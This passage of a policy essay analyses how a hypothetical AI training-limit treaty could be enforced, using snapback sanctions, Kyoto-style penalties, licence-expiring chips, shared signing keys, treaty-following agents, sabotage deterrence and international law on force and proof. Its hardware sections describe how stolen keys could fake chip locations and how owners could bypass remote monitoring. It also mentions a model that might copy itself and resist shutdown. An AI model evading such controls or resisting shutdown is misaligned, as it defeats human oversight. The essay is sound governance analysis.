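Iran, Russia and China called the procedure void. They argued that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and so could not complain about Iran's violations. Russia added that the joint commission had never decided to open the dispute procedure, and Iran said the Europeans had not exhausted that procedure. The Europeans replied that the deal's coordinator had confirmed their referral in January 2020, and Britain pointed out that the resolution requires only a notification.

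The text supports the Europeans on procedure because it lets a single participant act on its own belief. It does not cover cases where the complainant is itself in breach. An AI agreement could easily do so, for example by providing that a complaint stands whatever the complainant has done, and that B may bring its own complaint.

### Sanctions without a committee

More than a year later, governments still disagree about whether the sanctions are in force. China, Iran and Russia say that resolution 2231 and all its provisions expired on 18 October 2025. Iran repeated this in a letter of 2 December 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

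The old sanctions came with a committee to oversee them and a panel of experts to investigate violations. The dispute has disrupted both. At a Council meeting in March 2026, the United States accused Russia and China of blocking the committee's work, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) reported that by August the disagreement had held up the choice of leaders for the Council's other committees too. Russia and China also rejected eight candidates for the expert panel, and on 17 September they vetoed an extension of its mandate (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every state, but concedes in the Foreign, Commonwealth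 and Development Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate* that the panel will no longer operate.

The United States now wants a monitoring panel outside the Council's control. Its ambassador, Mike Waltz, says Russia sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025 (The National, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026), the kind of claim the experts would have checked.

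The reversed vote worked as its drafters intended, but it covered only one decision. Choosing a chair and appointing experts still required ordinary agreement. Sievers and Daws had noticed in 2020 that the resolution did not explicitly state what would happen to the committee. Drafters of an AI agreement could name and fund the monitors beforehand, so that they start work when the sanctions take effect.

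Snapback has also not brought Iran back into compliance. Britain says the IAEA cannot verify the size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, which includes more than 400 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. On 9 September 2026 the agency's Board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). But this is weak evidence about snapback, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites two months before the Europeans used it, which gave Iran other reasons to keep inspectors away.

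Snapback also requires earlier sanctions that can be restored. The Council had imposed sanctions for years, whereas A may never have imposed any on B. If A and B were the United States and China, the United States could suspend its controls on chip exports when the agreement began and restore them after a complaint. China could do the same with its controls on rare earths.

### A 30 per cent surcharge

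Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, most rich countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a fixed 30 per cent, and nobody had to show what damage the excess had done. If its limit was 500 million tonnes and it emitted 510 million, it would lose 13 million tonnes from its next allowance.

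It was a slow procedure. UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005) gave the decision to an enforcement branch of ten elected members and set time limits for each stage:

- three weeks for a preliminary look at the case
- ten weeks for the country's written defence
- four weeks to hold a hearing
- four weeks for a preliminary finding
- ten weeks for the country's reply
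- four weeks for the final decision

That adds up to 35 weeks, and the branch could extend every deadline after the first. The procedure for emission limits could not begin until countries had filed their last reports for the period, which Environment Canada's *A Climate Change Plan* said were due in April 2014. A country that began emitting too much in 2008 might therefore not face a decision until the end of 2014.

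Canada was far above its emissions limit when it gave notice of withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on 15 December 2011. The withdrawal took effect a year later, 16 days before the first period ended. UNFCCC's *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014) found it unclear which of Canada's duties for that period survived, but Canada plainly had none for the second, so it would have no future allowance to deduct from. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but declined new limits. The countries that stayed within the system met their first targets, some by buying credits, so the enforcement branch never applied the surcharge.

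An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring B to give up something it already has. If B's company had used a thousand undeclared H100s, B might have to surrender those and 300 more from its lawful stock. Losing all 1,300 would cost B about $40 million at the 2025 price. B would lose the chips immediately and would not get them back by leaving the agreement later.

The 30 per cent is still too low for a secret breach. If B loses 1.3 times what it gained whenever it is caught, it still benefits on average from cheating unless the chance of being caught is above 77 per cent (1 divided by 1.3). Under Kyoto, 30 per cent could work as a kind of interest on borrowed emissions because parties reported their emissions every year and experts reviewed the figures, but a hidden training run would not appear in such a report.

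### Chips that stop by default

Snapback and Kyoto both needed somebody to notice the breach. Engineers have proposed hardware that would not.

One proposal is a chip that slows down or stops when its licence runs out, until it receives a new licence with the right digital signature. To renew the licence, the owner has to show where the chip is and that it has not been used for forbidden training. B's hidden cluster would then slow down or stop even if A never learned that it existed.

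The licence must be short. A thousand H100s running at half speed perform about 4.3 × 10^22 operations a day. If B's company renewed the licences and then moved the chips to a secret site, a one-week licence would stop them at about 3 × 10^23, well below the upper limit. A 30-day licence would let them reach the limit with a week to spare. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s, so the licence should also stop a hidden cluster just below that size, which would reach the limit in little more than two days.

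The parties could also share control of the renewals. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a scenario in which the parties collectively hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt AI development by withholding its key. In another arrangement, a chip in B might need signatures from two of three keyholders: A, B and the treaty's technical body. B will always sign for itself, so its chips stop only if both A and the technical body refuse. If the chip instead needs signatures from both A and B, A can stop it alone. The required number of signatures is in effect a voting rule whose result nobody has to enforce.

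A third proposal, in Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues, needs no special chips. It requires owners to power off hardware whose use the technical body cannot verify, even if nobody has proved or suspects a breach. A new training method that looked like ordinary use of a model could trigger the rule.

But Article VII has two weaknesses in A's case. Inspectors can only watch clusters they know about, and B never declared this one. The draft also gives each member of its Executive Council a veto over the technical body's decisions, so if B is the United States or China, it could apparently block an order to switch off its own data centre. The Council would also decide whether to use remote deactivation, which the article lists as a possible method, so B would have to agree to that too. Drafters who want an automatic consequence would have to exempt it from these votes.

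### What exists in December 2026

Only one of these proposals, switching off declared machines while inspectors watch, is possible today, and no treaty requires it. Finke (2026) still hopes for shared keys but assumes in his analysis that the parties do not have them. Scher and colleagues (2025) estimated that chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be ready in months. They think deployment could then add one or two years if existing chips are retrofitted, or perhaps four if it has to wait for new chips.

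Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are somewhat more hopeful about one design. A secure processor beside the AI chip would control what the chip may do, and an enclosure around them would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Some Nvidia chips already offer "confidential computing", which can restrict a machine to running code that both sides have approved, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could resist a determined government.

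### Agents that refuse

A fixed consequence could also take effect before the breach, if the AI systems doing the work refused to take part. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes this for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions unless they would breach a designated treaty. An agent managing B's electricity supply, for example, would refuse to connect an undeclared data centre.

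The article presents this as a way for governments to make self-enforcing promises, with less intrusive monitoring of how each uses its agents. It argues that a state should be responsible for what its agents do, under an updated reading of the International Law Commission's articles. The agents would interpret the treaty by the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention, or by special rules with a tribunal to settle disputes.

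So far this is a proposal. Developers already train models to follow written principles, and the article mentions Defense Llama, a military model whose makers say they trained it partly on the laws of war. Scher and Thiergart thought a few years of research could probably make 2024 models refuse to violate international agreements. They warned that this might be as hard for much more capable systems as the general problem of making AI do what people intend.

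The proposal would help A less than it first appears. It focuses on agents that governments deploy and leaves out private ones, but a company trained B's model. An agent can also refuse only what it recognises as a breach, and B's officials could tell it that the site was on the register or divide the work among several agents so that none saw the whole. A would also need to know that B was using the treaty-following version, which is hard to check without access to B's computers. Treaty-following agents would probably be most useful for stopping officials who break the agreement without their government's approval.

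### Which consequences arrive in time

A response can stop a training run only if it comes before the run ends. The estimate of 23 days for a thousand H100s is based on 16-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues base their own timings on less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which cuts the estimate to about 12 days.

| Process | Time taken | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 H100s | 12 to 23 days | Possible now |
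| WTO banana dispute, from complaint to permission to retaliate | 3 years and 2 months | Completed in 1999 |
| Iran snapback, from notification to return of sanctions | 30 days | Used in 2025; validity disputed |
| Powering off a declared data centre | Probably hours once ordered | Possible now; no treaty requires it |
| Expiry of a chip licence | At most the length of the licence | Proposed |

Even if A had sent a snapback notice on the first day of B's run, the sanctions would have begun a week or more after the run finished. Drafters could shorten the waiting period to ten days, but sanctions take time to do damage. Snapback can therefore punish a run or deter later ones, but only the hardware measures could have interrupted B's run.

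### Mistakes and misuse

Mistakes can also trigger automatic consequences. A licence server might fail, or A's analysts might mistake a weather-forecasting centre for a training cluster. A data centre shut down by mistake can restart the next day, but the shutdown could do serious harm if hospitals or banks depend on it. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows milder steps, such as limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so B's existing services could continue while inspectors investigated.

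Mistaken sanctions are harder to undo. Russia and China cannot veto the return of sanctions under snapback, but lifting them again takes an ordinary resolution, which the United States, Britain or France can veto. Iran could therefore remain under sanctions even if the complaint had been wrong. An AI agreement could instead let the consequence expire after, say, 90 days unless inspectors had confirmed the breach by then or B had refused to admit them.

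A government might also use the trigger for its own purposes. The United States left the JCPOA in 2018. In August 2020 the Security Council rejected a US attempt to prolong an arms embargo on Iran, and six days later the United States invoked snapback, according to a memo published by Just Security (2020). Washington argued that resolution 2231 still named it as a participant even though it had left the deal. Nearly all the other members disagreed, and the Council took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored anyway, but almost nobody enforced them, and a new administration withdrew the claim in 2021. The other governments had stopped what they saw as an abuse, but only by refusing to recognise the trigger, and Russia and China also refused to recognise it when the Europeans used it in 2025.

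The temptation would be stronger in an AI agreement, because A could halt a commercial rival's data centres by alleging a breach. The best protection is probably to tie the consequence to events that outsiders can see. It is much easier to establish whether B admitted inspectors by the deadline than whether its non-performance was "significant". Clear triggers would also make it harder for B's friends to deny that anything had happened.

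### The foreign off-switch

Shared keys are targets for theft. Scher and Thiergart note that someone who extracted a chip's private key could make the chip report a false location. Someone who stole the keys that sign licences could keep a hidden cluster running indefinitely or refuse renewals to everyone else. Dividing the signing power among several keyholders makes both attacks harder, but it does not protect the chips, which may spend years in a building that B controls. Scher and colleagues think current technology probably has flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring. Until it improves, they would keep inspectors on site or leave the chips off. B could also use chips without the mechanism, and they note that China is developing its own supply chain.

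Governments may refuse such a device however secure it is. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. The United States would presumably object just as strongly to a Chinese key for its own data centres, particularly military ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues already allows foreign inspectors to be given less physical access at sensitive sites, where a government might prefer to hide a run.

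If the great powers reject shared keys, Finke expects reputation to be their main reason for complying, since they would face only minor material consequences. That may underestimate the alternatives. B might accept a rule under which its own technicians cut the power while foreign inspectors watch, because no foreign government could then switch off its chips remotely. B could still refuse to cut the power, but the inspectors would be there to see it.

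## The view that threatened states must protect themselves

If B's officials refuse to cut the power, the inspectors can only report it. On the fifth view, if A thinks its survival is at stake, it will act on the threat without waiting for a ruling or for damage. Supporters of this view are partly predicting what governments will do and partly defending it. Whether the model has caused harm is irrelevant, since A is responding to what the model might do. Whether B has broken the agreement hardly matters either, because a dangerous model would threaten A just as much if B had never signed one.

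### Leaving the agreement

The mildest way for A to protect itself is to withdraw from the agreement. Many arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention have such a clause, and Scher and colleagues include one in Article XV of their draft. The departing state makes this judgement itself, so A could cite the hidden run without proving a loss.

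The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal and the NPT requires three months. The draft requires 12 months, so that the other parties can make sure the departing state will be unable to build dangerous systems. Finke recommends four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a state outside the agreement acquired enough chips to reach the training limit and started building a data centre for them, a party that gave notice at that point would be free of the limit by the time its rival finished. Four months is not unusually short, since it falls at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010.

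But Finke's rival is an outsider that is catching up, whereas B is a party whose hidden cluster is already running. B's thousand chips could complete five consecutive runs of 10^24 FLOP in four months and fifteen in a year. Finke also assumes a much higher limit, roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. A company can probably install a thousand chips in an existing building in far less than four months, so by his reasoning a limit of 10^24 FLOP calls for a shorter notice period.

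If the agreement had no withdrawal clause, A might argue that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this argument only if the parties did not foresee the change, and parties that negotiate inspections have foreseen cheating. Finke thinks a more likely case is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties.

Leaving may also reward the violator. If the agreement has only two parties, A's departure lets B train above the limit openly, as B wanted. When the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations, Russia became free to openly deploy the kind of missile it had been accused of building. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, A would also lose its own large clusters if it left, while B kept the one it had hidden. A could avoid that loss by suspending the agreement for material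 breach, but this would also free B to exceed the limit.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A could instead stay in the agreement and threaten to stop B's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers will make such threats with or without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research group; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a rival is about to build superintelligence, a government will fear that the rival might use it to dominate everyone else, perhaps even by undermining nuclear deterrence, or might lose control of it. They think the government would sabotage the project first because either outcome would threaten its survival.

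They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then to physical strikes on data centres, with wider hostilities as the final threat. If each side expects the other to respond this way, neither should have reason to start a project that its rival will wreck.

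MAIM is less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests, because it threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme. They also present it as a route to agreements, since a government that fears sabotage has a reason to accept inspections, and a wary government will accept a limit only if it can detect and stop violations. They think states should discuss their red lines and avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a rush to superintelligence.

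### Why critics doubt that it would work

MAIM needs a red line, an act that triggers the response. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. In *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025), David Abecassis, who later worked on the draft treaty, objects that a foreign government could hardly see this line being crossed. AI speeds up research gradually, so a developer can approach the line in small steps, and the last stage might be too fast for anyone to respond. Abecassis also finds the argument for inspections circular, because a state must threaten sabotage to obtain them but cannot tell when to carry out the threat without them.

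Hendrycks and Khoja reply that under most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that vague threats can deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the threat. This is a fair answer to the complaint about precision, but it does less to solve the problem of seeing what B is doing, which is the main point of Jason Ross Arnold's critique in AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

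Hidden runs make that problem worse. Hendrycks and Khoja's argument relies on frontier projects needing billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. But B's cluster cost about $31 million and fits in an ordinary industrial building. As far as A knows, B has not started a recursion either, so MAIM in its original form gives A no reason to act.

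Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power, because outsiders can monitor these. A training limit works in much the same way and could give MAIM the clear line it lacks. But a line drawn early enough for outsiders to monitor will mostly catch models that are not yet dangerous, and B may not believe that A would risk a war over such a model.

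Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined project. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. If sabotage only causes delay, A has to threaten something worse, which raises the risk of war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability depends on each side having enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

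Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, raised a different difficulty in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. B loses its programme whether it gives in or A attacks, so it might as well carry on and hope that A does not attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even then, the threat makes B spend money on protection and steers it away from the riskiest methods, and that B's refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions to everyone.

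In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would attack American AI development enough to delay it by six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. The inputs are guesses, but they show how a plausible scenario can be improbable when it depends on three uncertain steps. The same figures give a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is high for a confrontation between nuclear powers.

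Two of the RAND critics, Mazarr and Mueller, would rather make such attacks unnecessary. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also relies on resilience, so that a state could survive a rival's lead without striking first. A could start building resilience without proving anything about B. But better defences would not help much if the danger is a model that escapes everyone's control.

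### Force under Article XII

Most arms control treaties leave the possibility of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it explicitly in Article XII of their draft, because they think deterrence is central to the agreement and works better when everyone knows what to expect. A party may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to. These actions include cyber operations, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware.

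Because the draft presumes what unauthorised runs are for, A would need only credible evidence of B's run and would not have to show that the model was dangerous. A run the size of DeepSeek-R1's might therefore allow a military strike.

The draft also requires A's actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, A must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It may not use the threat as an excuse to seize territory or change B's government, and it must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". A must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping as soon as security permits, and must stop once the coalition has certified that the prohibited activity has ceased.

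These limits are sensible, but A applies most of them to itself, since it decides whether its evidence is credible and whether the case is an emergency. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards, and the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines for disputes will persuade parties to wait for a ruling, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

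Under Article XII, the parties are also asked not to retaliate against an action that meets its conditions, or treat it as aggression. B will say that the strike on its data centre did not meet the conditions. The clause is more likely to influence B's allies, who could cite it as a reason to stay out.

### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state may also use force on another state's territory with that state's consent.

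The ban on threats is awkward for MAIM. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that if a use of force would be unlawful, a threat to use it is unlawful too. If A could not lawfully bomb B's data centre, it could not lawfully announce that it might.

Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The American legal scholars Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, thought Chinese AI development extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that a bid for dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". Article 51 applies to armed attacks, however, even if a frightened government may well see such a bid as an act of war. An accidental loss of control fits the article even less well, because B would not be attacking anyone.

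Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence may begin. *Interpreting the right of nations to self-defence* sets out a strict reading, under which a state may only repel an attack that is under way. Many governments also accept force against an imminent attack, and often cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, said Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A looser version of the imminence test allows force when a state is about to lose its last chance to prevent an attack. A would need that version, and would still have to show that B was planning to attack.

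Cyber sabotage is harder to classify. Corn and Jensen think most cyber operations, including ones that corrupt an AI developer's data, would fall below the threshold of force. They could still be unlawful intervention if A used them to coerce B in matters that B is entitled to decide for itself. B's complaint may be weaker if the coercion concerns the training limit, because B has agreed not to decide that matter alone. Some governments take a stricter view of sovereignty. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, describes a 2024 Austrian position paper that extends this view to industrial cyber espionage, and suggests that the same reasoning could cover access to AI training infrastructure. If A's operation is unlawful under this view, A could still try to defend it as a non-forcible countermeasure against B's breach.

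### Osirak, and Iran in 2025

Governments' reactions to two well-known preventive strikes on nuclear sites suggest how they might treat A. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel said Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. Iraq was a party to the NPT and accepted its inspections. Twelve days later the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter.

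Iran's position in 2025 was weaker than Iraq's had been. On 12 June the IAEA's Board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Both governments could point to a treaty body's finding of a breach, which A cannot, yet they based their legal case on self-defence. Israel cited an imminent threat and a last window of opportunity, and the United States said it was defending Israel.

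Few states openly accepted this view. At the Security Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes, while China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria were among those that questioned their legality. The International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* reports that a group of UN human rights experts called the attacks aggression and saw no evidence that Iran was about to use a nuclear weapon. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) adds that the strikes impeded a lawful alternative, the return of UN sanctions through snapback. Just Security notes that the legal scholar Michael Schmitt was more open to the idea that Israel had acted in lawful anticipatory self-defence.

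But the Council did not condemn the strikes as it had condemned the one in 1981, and some of America's allies avoided the legal question. Britain said that Iran's programme was a serious threat, that the United States had acted to alleviate it, and that Britain had not taken part. When the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, Canada and Australia said they supported US action to prevent an Iranian nuclear weapon. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) called that attack a manifest violation of the Charter and said such responses could weaken the ban on force. After the 2025 strikes, ANU Reporter's *Why the US strikes on Iran are illegal* had warned that other states could copy the argument.

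These reactions suggest that the law has changed less than the consequences of breaking it. If A is powerful, friendly states may well keep quiet about a strike on B. But Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons, so neither case is strong evidence of what would happen if A bombed a data centre in the United States or China.

The strikes are also uncertain evidence that force works. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the attack on Osirak pushed Iraq into a secret weapons programme, although one that used a slower technical route. In 2025 President Trump said the American bombs had obliterated Iran's enrichment sites, but other assessments suggested Iran could recover within months. If A bombed B's cluster, it would not destroy copies of the model kept elsewhere.

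Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* cites a Guardian report that a state deliberately attacked commercial data centres during the 2026 war with Iran, perhaps the first documented case. Even in a lawful war, A would have to treat B's site as civilian unless it could show that the site contributed to military action or was meant to. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker must also weigh the harm to civilians who depend on a shared facility and look for less damaging ways to achieve its aim. An attack on a training cluster that also ran a hospital's records would therefore be very hard to justify.

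### The plea of necessity

State A may have an easier argument if it does not use force. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state can plead necessity to excuse an otherwise unlawful act. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation it breached excludes that plea, or if the state helped cause the situation.

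A state can plead necessity even if there was no earlier breach. A would not have to show that B's government directed the company, or even that the run exceeded the limit. In 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began leaking oil. After salvage failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil. Nobody protested, although Liberia had not broken any promise to Britain.

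A state that pleads necessity must show a "grave and imminent peril", which is difficult. Hungary pleaded necessity when it abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, because it feared for its drinking water and wildlife. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest, and that a distant peril may still be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. But it found Hungary's fears too uncertain, and noted that Hungary had other ways to respond.

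In principle, this helps people who worry about superintelligence, since a catastrophe need not be close in time. In practice, A would have to establish that one was coming, and all it knows is that B's company trained a model of unknown ability. The International Law Commission accepts some scientific uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available clearly establishes the peril. Experts disagree too widely about AI for one training run of this size to meet that test. A would have a stronger case if it had an internal report showing that the model could copy itself and resist shutdown, but it would still have to explain why an inspection or a request to switch off the cluster could not deal with the danger.

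The plea cannot excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, which is a rule that states may not depart from even by agreement. The ban on aggression is one such norm. A could perhaps use the plea to justify seizing a shipment of chips bound for B, but not bombing their destination. Article 27 leaves open whether A must compensate B for the loss, but A should expect to pay if the chips proved to be for weather forecasting.

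### Can a treaty make an attack lawful?

Supporters of Article XII might answer that B consented to such measures when it signed. Consent can make foreign force lawful, as when a government invites another's troops to help it. But B would object to the missile attack when it came, and many lawyers doubt that consent given years earlier would still bind it. Article 103 of the Charter also gives Charter obligations priority over those in other treaties, and Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded.

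States have nonetheless agreed in treaties to let others intervene in them. In a 1960 treaty, Cyprus agreed that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each act to restore the constitutional order the treaty established. Turkey cited this right when it invaded in 1974, and its troops are still there. The African Union's founding treaty lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, but only if its Assembly decides to. Article XII is closer to the Cyprus treaty because it lets one state act on its own judgement, though it prohibits permanent occupation.

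Drafters could more easily defend asking B to consent to something narrower, such as letting a named inspection team disable undeclared chips at a site the team has entered. They could also require a Council decision first, with neither A nor B voting. These limits would not settle whether B could withdraw its consent at the last minute, but the arrangement would look much less like permission to go to war.

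None of this applies to a state that never joined the treaty. A treaty cannot bind a state without its consent, and the treaty's members cannot consent to an attack on that state's behalf. MIRI nevertheless says that anyone credibly moving towards superintelligence, party or not, would face measures escalating from sanctions to cyber operations and the seizure or disabling of hardware. Sanctions may be lawful, but the coalition would need the same justification for military action as it would without a treaty.

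The draft applies Article XII to former parties as well. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, which followed its announced withdrawal from the NPT. The UN Security Council imposed those sanctions, and its decisions bind all UN members, so the case is not a precedent for a coalition acting on its own.

The Council could do the same for AI. It can act against a threat to the peace before any attack or damage, so A would not have to prove that B's model had hurt anyone. If the United States and China both wanted to stop a smaller country's project, they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. If B were one of the five permanent members, it could veto the resolution.

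## How much proof of a breach is needed

Whichever of these routes A takes, other governments will first ask how it knows about the run. Without an injury requirement, A doesn't have to prove harm, but it still has to prove the breach. In a trade dispute, a breach is usually easy to prove because the offending tariff or subsidy appears in a published law. B's breach is harder to prove because the run took place in a building that B controls, and B's company holds the logs.

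How much proof A needs depends on what it wants to do. Suspicion alone is enough for A to question B or end voluntary cooperation. It is not enough for a countermeasure, which is unlawful if A is wrong about the breach, even if A honestly believed one had occurred.

### What judges have accepted

The International Court of Justice has no single standard of proof and requires more certainty for graver accusations. The *Corfu Channel* case shows how much the choice of accusation can matter. After two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, Britain argued that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. Its main witness, a naval officer called Kovacic, said he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav vessels shortly before. The International Court of Justice (1949) sent its own experts to the port to check, but found that such a grave charge needed "a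 degree of certainty that has not been reached here". A would have a similar problem if its only witness were an engineer who saw the chips arrive but not what the company did with them.

Britain won on a narrower claim, that Albania must have known about the mines. The Court held that a state's control of its territory does not prove that it knew what happened there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because this control often leaves the victim without direct evidence, the Court allowed the victim to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers. The minelayers would have needed at least two hours and would have passed within about 500 metres of the coast. When the British found the mines, Albania protested about the minesweeping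 but not the mines, and opened no inquiry.

A could look for the same kinds of facts. For example, B's officials might have approved the site's power connection, visited the site, and done nothing when A told them what was inside. B could not simply answer that it did not know. The Court said that a state in this position may have to explain itself and say what its own inquiries found.

Britain had collected much of its evidence by sweeping the channel for mines without Albania's consent. The Court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty but still relied on the recovered mines as evidence. If A's intelligence services broke into the company's network, A might likewise prove B's breach but be held responsible for a breach of its own.

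The International Court of Justice applied its highest standard of proof in its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's claim that Serbia had committed genocide. According to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), it requires "fully conclusive" evidence both to prove charges of exceptional gravity and to attribute the acts to the state. For the lesser claims that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

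B's lawyers could say that secretly building superintelligence is an exceptionally grave charge, even though a training run is nothing like genocide. A would therefore do better to accuse B of failing to declare a cluster. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes a presumption that unauthorised runs aim at superintelligence. That presumption makes the accusation more serious, so a tribunal might ask for better proof that the run took place.

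### When the accused withholds evidence

A refusal to cooperate may not settle the matter for A, because judges have been cautious about drawing conclusions from one. Serbia gave the Court only edited versions of some documents, and the Court refused to order full copies, observing that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence. Bosnia suggested that the Court might draw its own conclusions from Serbia's refusal, and the Court noted this but did not announce any. The Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, dissented and thought the missing passages could have helped to settle the central questions. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain withheld documents, citing naval secrecy, and the Court drew no conclusion from that.

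The Court went further on 19 November 2026, in its final judgment on Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that The Gambia won by nine votes to six, and that Myanmar must provide reparation to the victims even though The Gambia had suffered no injury. The Court kept the "fully conclusive" standard. But Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) explains that the Court drew inferences more freely where Myanmar had controlled the information, kept investigators out or failed to investigate. Myanmar had also broken an earlier order to preserve evidence. The six dissenting judges thought the majority had diluted the standard.

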